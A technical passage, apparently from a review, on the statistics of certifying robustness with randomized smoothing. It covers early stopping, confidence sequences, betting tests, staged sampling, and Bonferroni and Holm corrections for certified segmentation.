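Suppose x lies exactly on the boundary of a linear classifier, so that each vote goes to ĉ with probability 1/2 and every certificate is false. With α = 0.001, the bound can first exceed 1/2 after 10 votes, if all of them go to ĉ. This has probability 1/1,024, or 0.00098. An evaluator that didn't stop there can next stop at 14 votes, if at least 13 went to ĉ. A single test at n = 14 would have an error of 15/16,384, or 0.00092, which is also below α. But 10 of those 15 sequences have a dissenting vote among the first 10, so they add to the error from stopping at 10 votes. The total error from stopping at either point is 26/16,384,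 or 0.0016. By the 18th vote, when 16 votes for ĉ are enough, the total is 0.0019.

Checking the bound repeatedly as votes come in raises the chance of a false certificate to about 3% by 100,000 votes, under a normal approximation. That is thirty times α. If sampling never ends, a false certificate is certain, because the bound's margin stays at about 3.1 standard errors while the running average eventually deviates from the true mean by more than any fixed number of standard errors.

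In a simulation in *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022), a t-test repeated after every observation had a nominal error rate of 10%, but the actual rate was 70% after 500 observations. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) notes that people often monitor experiments this way, although statisticians have known about the problem since at least 1969.

Stopping early can raise the error above α only if the evaluator certifies before the planned n. An evaluator who watches the votes, abstains whenever they look bad and otherwise waits until the planned n to certify still has an error of at most α, because abstaining makes no claim. Abstaining too soon only loses certificates that the full sample would have supported.

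### Deciding on one radius

Early stopping saves the most sampling when the evaluator cares about a single radius r, chosen in advance, which Voráček calls by far the most common setting in the robustness literature. The evaluator then tests whether p_A exceeds Φ(r/σ), the probability that the theorem requires for that radius. After each vote, the procedure can declare p_A above this threshold, declare it below, or draw another copy. The aim is to use as few copies as possible while keeping the chance of a wrong declaration at or below α.

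For any one input, p_A is either above the threshold or below it, so only one kind of mistake is possible. The tests for certifying and for giving up can therefore each use their full error level.

The number of copies needed depends mainly on the distance between p_A and the threshold. When that distance is small, halving it requires about four times as many copies, and if p_A equals the threshold, a valid procedure may never reach a decision. In practice, the procedure needs a limit on the number of copies and abstains if it reaches that limit without a decision.

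### Stages of growing size

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, test at a few planned sample sizes. Their procedure, CERTIFYADP, has s stages with sample sizes n₁ < n₂ < … < n_s:

1. Choose ĉ from 100 noisy copies, as in CERTIFY.
2. In stage i, draw n_i fresh copies and count the votes for ĉ.
3. Compute a lower bound on the probability of ĉ at level α/s. If it is at least Φ(r/σ), certify ĉ at radius r and stop.
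4. Compute an upper bound at level β/(s − 1), where β is the allowed chance of giving up wrongly before the last stage. If the upper bound is below Φ(r/σ), abstain and stop.
5. Otherwise go on to the next stage. After the last stage, abstain.

In most of the experiments, the stages use 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies, and α and β are both 0.001. For r = σ, the required probability is 0.841, and the first stage certifies an input with at least 96 votes out of 100 and abandons one with 70 or fewer. A single test with 100 copies at the full α would need 95 votes, so correcting for four stages raises the threshold at this stage by one vote.

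Both divisions are Bonferroni corrections, so the chance of a false certificate is at most α and the chance of wrongful early abstention is at most β. The β bound does not cover abstention after the last stage.

The limit β on the probability of abstaining applies only to inputs whose p_A meets the theorem's threshold. Horváth and colleagues end their proof by describing β as a limit on abstaining when g is robust. That is too strong, because g can be robust at r even when p_A is below the threshold.

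Dividing α by s also lowers the ceiling on the radius unless the last stage is larger than CERTIFY's sample. Setting (α/s)^(1/n_s) equal to α^(1/n) gives

n_s = n(1 + ln s / ln(1/α)),

which is about 120,000 for four stages and n = 100,000.

Each stage could add its votes to the earlier ones, instead of using only fresh copies, and compute the bound from the running total at the same level α/s. This is valid because the union bound doesn't require independence. The third stage would then use 11,100 votes instead of 10,000 without sampling more copies.

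### Where the savings come from

Horváth and colleagues tested three plans for sampling in stages on CIFAR-10, using a single network at σ = 0.25 and r = 0.25. Two stages of 1,000 and 110,000 copies reduced the average number of copies per image by a factor of 10, compared with using 100,000 for every image. Adding a stage of 10,000 raised the factor to 17, and starting with 100 copies raised it to 20. Certified accuracy was 60.0% under all three plans.

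With four stages, 3% of the images reached the last one. The shares that stopped at each stage imply an average of about 4,900 copies per image, with nearly three quarters of all copies used on that 3%. The saving therefore depends mostly on how many images have a p_A close to the threshold. With another training method, which makes the network's labels more consistent under noise, 1.8% of images reached the last stage and the saving was a factor of 34.

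The factor falls to between 5 and 6 at r = 0.75, which is 3σ. The required probability is then 0.9987, and even a unanimous vote in the first or second stage can't establish that. So those stages can only end sampling early for bad inputs, and every certificate needs at least the third stage's 10,000 copies.

The largest reported gain is for an ensemble of ten networks whose scores are averaged. The procedure ran five networks first and skipped the rest when those five agreed. At σ = r = 0.25, this reduced the number of copies 55-fold and the running time 67-fold, although the paper's introduction gives 55-fold as the reduction in mean certification time. At σ = 0.5 and r = 1.5, the reductions were 6-fold for copies and 12-fold for running time.

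### A sample size for each input

CERTIFYADP needs a radius in advance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, compute a separate radius for each input, as is usual, but vary the sample size. The user sets a maximum sample size, such as 100,000, and the largest acceptable loss of radius compared with using that maximum, such as 0.05.

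A pilot of 1,000 copies gives a rough two-sided interval for p_A. For each end of the interval, a precomputed table lists the smallest sample size that keeps the loss within the limit. The procedure takes the larger of the two, draws the remaining copies and computes a Clopper-Pearson bound from all the votes, including the pilot's.

This worked well on ImageNet at σ = 1. With a maximum of 100,000 copies per image and a loss limit of 0.05, sampling used 26,000 copies per image on average, and the time for 500 images fell from 962 minutes to 250. The average certified radius, counting misclassified and abstained images as zero, was 0.958. Giving every image 26,000 copies took the same time and gave an average radius of 0.917. The difference in certified accuracy was largest at a radius of 3.5, where early stopping reached 13.4% and uniform sampling reached zero, because 26,000 unanimous votes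 certify at most 3.46σ. Uniform sampling did slightly better at small radii.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the chosen sample size keeps the loss within the limit. They calculate this loss as if ĉ got exactly a share p_A of the votes at both sample sizes, so the actual loss on a given run can differ. The proof doesn't cover the chance of a false certificate, which needs a separate argument because the pilot votes determine when sampling stops and then count again in the final bound.

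The effect depends on whether the sample size rises or falls with the pilot's vote count. Under a limit on the absolute loss, it rises, so a pilot count that is high by chance leads to a larger sample, in which the pilot has less weight. A normal approximation indicates that this keeps the error at or below α. Chen and colleagues also offer a limit on the relative loss, under which the sample size falls over part of the range as p_A rises. A pilot count that is high by chance can then end sampling sooner, as in the coin-toss example, and the error can exceed α. The excess should be small when the pilot is only a few per cent of the final sample.

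The pseudocode can also return a label with a radius computed for a different class. It returns the class that led in the pilot, but computes the bound from the votes of whichever class leads in the full sample.

Both problems disappear if the final bound uses only fresh votes for the pilot's leading class. The sample size is then fixed before those votes are drawn, and the proof for CERTIFY applies. This would require 1,000 extra copies per image.

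### Intervals that hold at every sample size

With a confidence sequence, the evaluator does not have to plan when to stop. The sequence gives an interval after every vote, and with probability at least 1 − α all of these intervals contain the true probability. The guarantee therefore covers the interval at which the evaluator stops, whatever the reason for stopping. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that an ordinary confidence interval requires the sample size or the stopping time to be fixed in advance.

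The simplest construction spreads α over infinitely many tests. Using level α/(n(n + 1)) after the n-th vote would be valid, because

1/(1·2) + 1/(2·3) + 1/(3·4) + … = (1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + … = 1.

But this assigns most of α to early votes. At n = 65,536, the level is α divided by 4.3 billion, and the margin is about twice as wide as a single test's.

Voráček computes a new interval only when the sample size reaches a power of two. At n = 2^k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the level is

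α_k = α/(k(k + 1)).

The sum is again α, so by the union bound all the intervals hold together with probability at least 1 − α. Since 65,536 is 2¹⁶, the level there is α/272, and the margin is only about 1.35 times that of a single test. (His theorem uses randomized Clopper-Pearson intervals, but ordinary ones are valid too.)

When the number of votes is between two powers of two, the evaluator uses the last interval computed. That interval uses more than half of the votes drawn so far, so its margin is at most about √2 times as wide as necessary. If a later interval has a worse lower bound than an earlier one, the evaluator can keep the earlier bound, because all the intervals hold at once.

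The price of unlimited looking grows very slowly. The margin depends on ln(1/α_k), which equals ln(1/α) + ln(k(k + 1)). The second term is roughly 2 ln k, and k is log₂ n, so the width is at most a constant times

√((ln(1/α) + ln ln n)/n).

No confidence sequence can avoid the ln ln n term. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a running average keeps deviating from its mean by about √(2p(1 − p) ln ln n / n), however large n becomes, and the intervals have to cover those deviations.

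Doubling the sample size between tests simplifies the proof but wastes samples in practice, since an evaluator who narrowly fails to reach a decision at 1,024 votes can't test again until 2,048. In the experiments, Voráček increased the sample size by 10% between tests and ran the k-th test at level 5α/((k + 4)(k + 5)). These levels also sum to α over all tests.

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) reviews asymptotic confidence sequences, which are only approximately valid. They let an analyst who starts with enough data stop early without raising the error probability by much, but a certificate whose error probability must be at most α requires an exact confidence sequence.

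### Betting against a probability

The other construction treats the test as a series of bets. Suppose someone claims that ĉ gets each vote with probability p, and offers bets at the matching odds. A bet on ĉ returns 1/p times the stake if ĉ gets the vote, and a bet against ĉ returns 1/(1 − p) times the stake if it doesn't. A gambler starts with 1 and, before each vote, bets a share q̂ of their current wealth on ĉ and the rest against it.

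A vote for ĉ multiplies the wealth by q̂/p, and any other vote multiplies it by (1 − q̂)/(1 − p). If the claimed p is correct, the expected factor is

p · q̂/p + (1 − p) · (1 − q̂)/(1 − p) = 1,

whatever q̂ is. The game is then fair, and no betting strategy makes money on average. If p is wrong, a good strategy makes the wealth grow exponentially, and a large fortune is evidence against p.

By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α in a fair game is at most α. To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching 1/α. The expected wealth is still at most 1. If the gambler reaches 1/α with probability P, the expected wealth is at least P/α, so P can't exceed α. The bound holds for every stopping time, so checking the wealth after each vote needs no further correction.

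The gambler still has to choose q̂. If the true probability q were known, staking the share q on ĉ would make the wealth grow fastest in the long run. This rule is the Kelly criterion, from J. L. Kelly's work on gambling and information theory. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) describes that work's place in this history. Since q is unknown, the gambler has to estimate it from earlier votes. The observed frequency does not work as the estimate, because after one vote for ĉ it is 1, so the gambler stakes everything on ĉ and loses it all at the first vote against ĉ.

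Voráček uses the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimate, which adds half a vote to each side. If ĉ has H of the first t votes, the next stake is

q̂ = (H + 1/2)/(t + 1).

Write x_i = 1 if the i-th vote goes to ĉ and x_i = 0 otherwise, and q̂_i for the share staked on ĉ before that vote. The wealth after t votes is then

W_t(p) = ∏ (q̂_i/p)^(x_i) · ((1 − q̂_i)/(1 − p))^(1 − x_i),

where the product runs over i = 1, …, t.

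A full confidence sequence requires one such game for every p between 0 and 1 and discards each p whose wealth reaches 1/α. The stakes don't depend on p, and the logarithm of the wealth is a convex function of p with its minimum at the observed frequency H/t. The surviving values therefore form an interval, and a binary search can find its ends without checking every p.

For a fixed radius r, one game against the threshold p = Φ(r/σ) is enough. If its wealth reaches 1/α while the observed frequency is above the threshold, the wealth against every smaller p is at least as large, so the procedure rules them all out and certifies r. If the frequency is below the threshold at that point, the procedure stops without certifying r. The wealth depends only on the number of votes for each side, so a program can compute before sampling begins which vote counts trigger each decision.

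### Ten votes or thirteen

With a threshold of p = 1/2, which corresponds to a radius of zero, and α = 0.001, the gambler's wealth has to reach 1/α = 1,000. If all t votes go to ĉ, that wealth is (2t choose t) / 2^t.

| Unanimous votes | Next stake on ĉ | Wealth against p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 180 |
| 12 | 0.96 | 660 |
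| 13 | 0.96 | 1,270 |

When every vote goes to ĉ, the betting test certifies after 13 votes. A test with a sample size set in advance needs 10, because 1/1,024 is just below α. The union-bound sequence needs 16 because it tests only at powers of two. The betting test needs three more votes than the fixed-size test because the gambler doesn't know the true probability. A gambler who knew that ĉ wins every vote would stake everything and double the wealth each time, reaching 1,024 after 10 votes.

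With the planned sample of 10, the procedure abstains if one vote goes against ĉ. The betting test can keep sampling and still certify after 19 votes if 18 of them are for ĉ.

Wealth moves in jumps, so it usually overshoots 1/α, as it does here in going from 660 to 1,270. This overshoot makes the true error smaller than α. *Near-Optimal Non-Parametric Sequential Tests and Confidence Sequences with Possibly Dependent Observations* (2022) identifies it as the key to how conservative such tests are.

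### The ideal test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, shows how much room for improvement remains. In betting terms, it is the game in which the gambler stakes the true probability q from the start. Ignoring overshoot, the average number of votes it needs to certify is

ln(1/α) / (q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))).

Nobody can run this test on a real input, because q is the unknown p_A, but it is useful for comparison. For r = σ/2, the threshold is 0.691. At α = 0.001, the approximate average numbers of copies, excluding those used to choose the class, are as follows.

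| True p_A | Wald's test | Betting | Four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 55 | 70 | 140 |
| 0.75 | 830 | 1,200 | 4,000 |
| 0.70 | 40,000 | 70,000 | 125,000 |

At 0.75, the staged procedure is less efficient because of the gaps between its sample sizes. About 30% of these inputs narrowly fail at 1,000 copies and have to draw 10,000 more. At 0.70, the staged procedure uses more copies than CERTIFY, while the betting test still uses fewer than CERTIFY.

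### Measured sample counts

Voráček compared the methods on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, then retrained the network and repeated the experiment. The table shows the average number of copies needed for a decision.

| Network | Radius | Staged | Union bound | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| First | 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| First | 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |
| Retrained | 0.5 | 4,150 | 2,665 | 2,206 |
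| Retrained | 1.25 | 2,266 | 1,674 | 1,665 |
| Retrained | 2 | 4,760 | 3,717 | 3,932 |

The betting test needed fewer copies than the staged procedure in every row, by a factor between 1.2 and 3.7. Retraining had a larger effect at r = 0.5, where it quadrupled the betting test's count. These averages depend heavily on how many images lie near the threshold, so the factor of 3.7 from the first row shouldn't be taken as typical. Running times improved somewhat less than sample counts. At r = 0.5, the first network took 0.13 seconds per image with the staged procedure and 0.05 seconds with either confidence sequence.

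The two confidence sequences perform about equally well, although the union bound is better in theory because its width contains ln ln n where the width of the betting intervals contains ln n. This makes little difference at realistic sample sizes. After 65,536 unanimous votes, allowing early stopping adds 6.1 to the logarithm for the betting sequence and 5.6 for the union bound. The betting test can also be checked after every vote.

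Voráček also ran the methods until a two-sided 99.9% interval for p_A was narrower than a given width. This is close to Chen and colleagues' aim of limiting the loss of radius, and a confidence sequence achieves it with a guarantee, by stopping once the interval is short enough. Averages over 500 images were:

| Width | Staged | Union bound | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 81,080 | 21,513 | 20,918 |
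| 0.02 | 94,900 | 49,198 | 47,215 |
| 0.01 | 768,560 | 197,628 | 199,771 |

### Is the staged method only a heuristic?

The staged procedure of Horváth and colleagues controls the error rate at α by a union bound over its s planned tests. Voráček's own union-bound sequence rests on the same argument, so he is wrong about the error rate when he says, in comparing the two methods, that theirs "is only a heuristics". The staged procedure is in effect a coarse confidence sequence with four looks, each given an equal share of α.

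The remark is fairer as a comment on efficiency. Nothing in the theory makes 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 the right stages, and Voráček shows that every such plan involves a compromise. If the stages are few and widely spaced, sampling for a borderline input has to continue until the next stage before it can stop. Adding stages leaves a smaller share of α for each, which hurts most at small sample sizes. The width of his sequences is provably within a constant factor of the best possible (for the betting version, up to the logarithmic term). He uses the same word for Chen and colleagues' method, where it fits better because their theorem doesn't limit false certificates.

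Some papers still use fixed sample sizes. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which certifies perceptual hashes (fingerprints for recognising altered copies of an image), draws a preset number of noisy copies and computes a Clopper-Pearson bound. This makes sense for papers that report a radius for every image, because a fixed sample size can certify a larger radius from the same number of votes. After 100,000 unanimous votes, the Clopper-Pearson bound certifies 3.81σ and the betting sequence certifies 3.65σ. The betting sequence needs about 197,000 votes to reach 3.81σ.

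## How are many outputs certified at once?

The procedures so far certify one label per input. In image segmentation, a network labels every pixel, for example as road, car or pedestrian, and one small perturbation can change many of these labels at once. An image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels has about 2.1 million labels. Certifying each one at α = 0.001 without a correction could produce about 2,100 false certificates on average, and just one false certificate makes a claim about the whole image false.

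Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, describe two direct extensions of CERTIFY and explain why both fail. The first treats the complete set of pixel labels as a single class, so more than half of the noisy copies have to agree on every pixel. Even if f labels each of 100 pixels correctly on 99% of copies, independently of the others, it labels all 100 correctly on only 37% of copies. The second runs CERTIFY on every pixel at level α/N, where N is the number of pixels, and reports the smallest radius. This procedure abstains on the entire image because of a single pixel on the edge of a car where f's label varies between "car" and "road".

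### One threshold for all pixels

Their own procedure, SegCertify, abstains pixel by pixel and fixes the radius in advance. The user picks a threshold τ of at least 1/2.

1. As in CERTIFY, guess a class ĉᵢ at each pixel i from n₀ noisy copies, then count its votes nᵢ among n fresh copies.
2. For each pixel, test the hypothesis that f returns ĉᵢ with probability at most τ. The p-value is P(Bin(n, τ) ≥ nᵢ).
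3. Apply a multiple-testing correction to the N p-values, with a family-wise error rate of α.
4. Return ĉᵢ at every pixel where the correction rejects the hypothesis, and abstain at the others. The radius for all returned labels is σΦ⁻¹(τ).

With τ = 0.75 the radius is 0.67σ, or 0.17 at σ = 0.25. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the certificate covers a change of up to 0.17 to a single value. An attacker who spreads a perturbation of the same total size evenly over the image's 6.3 million colour values can change each by less than 0.0001.

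Fischer and colleagues define a model that returns a pixel's top class if its probability exceeds τ and abstains otherwise. They claim in a theorem that this model's output stays the same everywhere within the radius. This claim is too strong, because the proof only guarantees that the probability stays above 1/2. In the worst case, a perturbation of 0.5σ lowers a pixel's probability from 0.76 to 0.58, and the model then abstains. The model may therefore abstain within the radius, but it never switches to a different label. Ruling out abstention as well, up to 0.67σ, would require a probability of at least 0.91 at the original image.

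### Why 100 copies can be enough

As with a single label, even a unanimous vote requires a minimum number of copies. At a level of α/N for each pixel, that minimum is ln(N/α)/ln(1/τ), which the table lists for α = 0.001.

| Threshold τ | Radius | Copies for one pixel | Copies for 2.1 million pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 31 |
| 0.75 | 0.67σ | 25 | 75 |
| 0.95 | 1.64σ | 135 | 419 |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 688 | 2,136 |

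Correcting for 2.1 million pixels only triples the number of copies. The formula also explains why one of Fischer and colleagues' accuracy curves, which used 300 copies, fell gradually up to τ = 0.92 and then collapsed. For 2.1 million pixels, 300 unanimous votes can't establish a threshold above 0.931.

Estimating a separate radius for each pixel takes far more copies, because the lower bound has to be close to the true probability. Suppose there are a million pixels, and f returns the top class at one of them with probability 0.95. About 200 copies are nearly always enough to show that this probability exceeds 0.75. The true probability gives a radius of 1.64σ, and certifying a radius within 5% of that takes about 24,000 copies.

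The saving comes from testing only whether each pixel's class probability exceeds τ, not from a more powerful test. For the same votes and level, the binomial test rejects exactly when the Clopper-Pearson bound is at least τ. With a Bonferroni correction, an evaluator can therefore compute an individual radius for every pixel from SegCertify's votes without further sampling, and all the radii hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α. Most of these radii would be much smaller than the true probabilities support.

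### What a million tests cost

With a million pixels and α = 0.001, the Bonferroni correction sets the level of each pixel's test to one in a billion. For n = 100 and τ = 0.75, a pixel needs 89 votes for the guessed class if it is tested alone, and 98 if it is one of a million. The next table shows the chance that a pixel reaches the required count.

| True probability of the class | One test, n = 100 | A million tests, n = 100 | A million tests, n = 200 |
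|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 70% | 0.2% | 21% |
| 0.95 | 99.6% | 12% | 98% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 92% | 100% |

At n = 100, the correction has almost no effect on pixels that f labels consistently, but it causes abstention on most pixels that f labels with intermediate consistency. All three classes in the table are well above the threshold, so every abstention is a type-2 error. Doubling the number of copies recovers most of the pixels lost at 0.95.

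Fischer and colleagues saw this loss in an experiment with 100 artificial components, each with two possible classes. As they raised the base classifier's error rate to 10%, SegCertify certified fewer components with 100 copies, but still certified nearly all of them with 1,000. The loss comes from the test on the second batch. With a Bonferroni correction for 100 components, a class needs at least 93 of the 100 votes, and a class with probability 0.9 gets that many in only 21% of runs. Fischer and colleagues attribute the loss to wrong guesses from the first batch, but that can't be the reason, because a class with probability 0.9 practically never loses a vote among 100 copies.

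### Holm's procedure

Bonferroni uses the level α/N for every test, as if all N hypotheses could be true. Holm's procedure, from 1979, relaxes the level as it rejects hypotheses:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), and so on, up to α/1 for the largest.
3. Reject each hypothesis whose p-value is at or below its level, and stop at the first one that isn't. Retain that hypothesis and all later ones.

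Suppose there are four outputs with p-values 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.0004 and 0.2, and α = 0.001.

| p-value | Bonferroni level | Bonferroni | Holm level | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00025 | certify | 0.00025 | certify |
| 0.0003 | 0.00025 | abstain | 0.00033 | certify |
| 0.0004 | 0.00025 | abstain | 0.0005 | certify |
| 0.2 | 0.00025 | abstain | 0.001 | abstain |

Bonferroni certifies one output and Holm certifies three. Holm never certifies fewer, because none of its levels is below α/N.

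To prove that Holm controls the family-wise error rate, let m be the number of true hypotheses, meaning outputs whose probability is in fact at most τ. If m is zero, no false certificate is possible. Otherwise, suppose the procedure rejects at least one true hypothesis, and let the first one be in position k of the sorted list. The k − 1 hypotheses before it are all false, and there are only N − m false hypotheses, so

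k − 1 ≤ N − m, and therefore N − k + 1 ≥ m.

The p-value in position k is at most α/(N − k + 1), which is at most α/m. So a false certificate requires at least one of the m true hypotheses to have a p-value of α/m or less. Each has such a p-value with probability at most α/m, so by the union bound, the probability of a false certificate is at most m · α/m = α.

In the example, the third output gets level α/2. If the first two certificates are true, only two hypotheses can still be true, and α/2 is the Bonferroni level for two tests. If one of the first two is false, that error is already accounted for in the proof.

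### All pixels share the same noise

SegCertify runs f once on each noisy copy and records the labels of all the pixels. This makes segmentation practical, since separate noise for every pixel would require two million times as many runs of f. Sharing the noise also makes the votes for different pixels dependent. If a noisy copy causes f to label one pixel of a car "road", it probably does the same to neighbouring pixels.

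Bonferroni and Holm remain valid under any dependence between pixels because both proofs use only the union bound. They do require each p-value to be valid on its own, which holds because the n votes at a single pixel come from independent copies. Dependence between pixels affects only how conservative the correction is. If the votes at all pixels were identical, a single test at level α would be enough, and dividing α by N would be far stricter than necessary.

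Exploiting the dependence would require estimating it. Fischer and colleagues mention methods that estimate it by repeatedly resampling the data, but consider them generally infeasible for so many pixels. The Šidák correction instead assumes that the tests have no negative dependence. It replaces α/N with 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N), which is only 0.05% larger at α = 0.001, so it would hardly help even if the assumption held.

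### Results on street scenes

Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on 100 images from Cityscapes, a set of traffic scenes with 19 evaluated classes. They trained the network with noise of σ = 0.25 and used n₀ = 10 and α = 0.001. In some runs they shrank the noisy image before passing it to the network and enlarged the labels afterwards. A pixel counts toward accuracy only if its certified label is correct.

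| Image scale | σ | τ | n | Radius | Certified accuracy | Abstained | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.17 | 84% | 7% | 70 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.41 | 83% | 11% | 229 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.34 | 82% | 13% | 71 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.17 | 88% | 6% | 76 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.17 | 88% | 11% | 93 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.34 | 34% | 40% | 92 |

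At full scale, the noise-trained network labels 91% of pixels correctly without certification, so certifying a radius of 0.17 lowers accuracy by only three points. An ordinary network reaches 97%. The mean overlap between predicted and true regions, which weights each class equally, falls further, from 0.81 for the ordinary network to 0.59 with SegCertify. This suggests that rarer classes are affected most. Shrinking the image averages out some of the noise, which explains the difference between 82% and 34% at σ = 0.5.

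On Pascal Context, a more varied set of photographs with 59 classes, the best certified accuracy was 55%, with abstentions on 22% of pixels. For three-dimensional objects made of 2,048 points, Fischer and colleagues needed at least 1,000 copies and certified between 47% and 78% of points correctly at τ = 0.75. Moving a point can put it on a different part of the object, which can change its correct label.

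The choice between Holm and Bonferroni barely mattered in most settings. On Cityscapes, Bonferroni typically led to at most 0.3 percentage points more abstentions than Holm, and on Pascal Context the difference was below 0.01 points. The exception was a network that averages its output over several image scales, where Bonferroni raised abstentions by 1.7 points and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. In one setting Bonferroni abstained slightly less often than Holm, which is impossible on the same votes, so the runs presumably used different noise and the smallest differences may be due to chance.

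The small difference follows from the binomial distribution. With 2.1 million pixels, n = 100 and τ = 0.75, Bonferroni requires 98 votes. Holm lowers the requirement to 97 once more than 77% of the pixels have at least 98 votes, and to 96 only once more than 97% have at least 97. Since SegCertify abstained on at least 6% of pixels, Holm could lower the requirement by only one vote on a typical image. Holm is still the better choice because it takes 0.1 seconds per image and can't reduce the number of certificates.

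Other work also combines a threshold with abstention. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies this combination to maps that show which pixels influenced a prediction. *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses it to certify which components belong to a circuit, a small part of a network that performs a particular task. Its perturbations are edits to the set of examples used to find the circuit.

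### One perturbation against many outputs

SegCertify checks separately for each pixel whether some perturbation within the radius can change its predicted class. But an attacker must choose one perturbation for the whole image, and a perturbation that changes the prediction at one pixel may not change it at another. A collective certificate uses this constraint to bound how many outputs a single perturbation can change.

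With the same noise everywhere, each pixel's certificate covers a ball around the image that extends equally in every direction, so considering the pixels together gives the same count as considering them one by one. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) therefore use different noise for different outputs in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*. To label a pixel, they add little noise nearby and more far away, so the certificate tolerates larger changes in distant regions.

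Suppose one pixel lies in the left half of an image and another in the right half. For each, σ is 0.5 in its own half and 2 in the other, and the top-class probability is 0.84, so Φ⁻¹(p_A) = 1. If a perturbation has length a in the pixel's own half and b in the other half, the label is safe as long as

a²/0.5² + b²/2² < 1.

An attacker can break either certificate alone with a perturbation of length 0.5, but breaking both takes a length of at least 0.69. For lengths between 0.5 and 0.69, certifying each pixel separately guarantees neither label, while the collective certificate guarantees that at least one stays unchanged. For many outputs, Schuchardt and colleagues find the attacker's best allocation with an integer linear program, or bound it with a faster relaxation that remains sound.

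The collective certificate needs lower bounds on every output's probability that all hold simultaneously. Schuchardt and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction in general, but also allow the Holm correction where a certificate depends on only one class probability, as with Gaussian noise. For Holm, they sort the outputs by votes and compute Clopper-Pearson bounds at levels α/N, α/(N − 1), ..., α.

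Holm's proof does not cover this because it assumes hypotheses that are fixed before the votes come in. Here, each output's threshold is the highest one its own votes can support. If two outputs have probabilities 0.99 and 0.90, and there are enough copies that the first always gets more votes, then the first output's bound always has level α/2 and the second's has level α. Each bound fails with probability close to its level, so the chance that at least one fails can approach 1.5α. For ten well-separated outputs, it can approach 2.9α.

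Holm is valid if the evaluator sets each output's threshold without using the votes that test it. Counting the pixels that are robust at one preset radius meets this condition, since the threshold is Φ(r/σ) for every pixel. For localized noise, the evaluator could use the first batch to choose a different threshold for each output, then test it on fresh copies. Bonferroni is the safe choice when the certificate needs the best bound the votes support.

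*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) also certifies totals for a whole image, such as the number of stable pixels or the share of an object that the network misses. This kind of certificate is less informative than one for specific pixels, but it still covers every perturbation within the budget.

### Certifying a coarser label

SegCertify abstains when f's votes are split between two classes, even if the classes are closely related. If a pixel gets 60 votes for "car", 39 for "truck" and one for "building", no single class reaches the required 98. But 99 votes went to some kind of vehicle, which is enough to certify "vehicle". *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) presents a procedure based on this idea, using a tree of classes that runs from specific to general.

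Their procedure, AdaptiveCertify, averages the network's class scores over the first batch of copies. The smaller the gap between the top two classes at a pixel, the more general the label it tests there. It then counts fresh votes at that level and applies the same binomial test and correction as SegCertify. SegCertify's guarantee still holds because there is still one test per pixel and the procedure chooses the level without using the fresh votes.

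One could also use the fresh votes to choose how general a label to report. If the guess from the first batch is "car", one would test "car", "vehicle" and every more general label above them at significance level α/N, and report the most specific one that passes. This needs no further correction because any vote for "car" is also a vote for "vehicle", so a more general label always has at least as many votes. If any label whose probability is at most τ passes, then the most general such label passes too, and that happens with probability at most α/N.

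Over the first 100 images of each dataset, the share of pixels without a certificate fell as follows.

| Dataset | SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 7.3% | 5.2% |
| ACDC (driving in bad conditions) | 21.8% | 16.4% |
| Pascal Context | 20.6% | 16.1% |
| COCO-Stuff (171 classes) | 21.7% | 14.2% |

The label "vehicle" is less informative than "car", so Anani and colleagues also score how informative the correct labels are. A label for a single class scores 1, and a label that covers G of the C classes scores 1 − ln G/ln C. With 19 classes, a label that covers four of them scores 0.53. The gains on this measure are only 0.01 or 0.02, for example from 0.89 to 0.90 on Cityscapes and from 0.52 to 0.54 on COCO-Stuff. Most of the newly certified pixels therefore add little information, though "vehicle" may be specific enough for a car's planner.

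### Allowing some false certificates

A user who can tolerate a few wrong pixels could choose a weaker guarantee than control of the family-wise error rate, such as limiting the probability of k or more false certificates to α. Testing each of the N pixels at level kα/N achieves this. The expected number of false certificates is then at most kα, so by Markov's inequality the probability of k or more is at most α. Fischer and colleagues use a stepwise version, which improves on this test as Holm's method improves on Bonferroni's.

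In experiments with a million artificial components, allowing a single error produced a large gain. Such a gain can come from requiring just one fewer vote. For example, with n = 100, τ = 0.75, α = 0.001 and a true probability of 0.95 for every component, the Holm correction requires 98 votes and certifies 12% of the components. Allowing one error lowers the requirement to 97 votes and raises the share certified to 26%.

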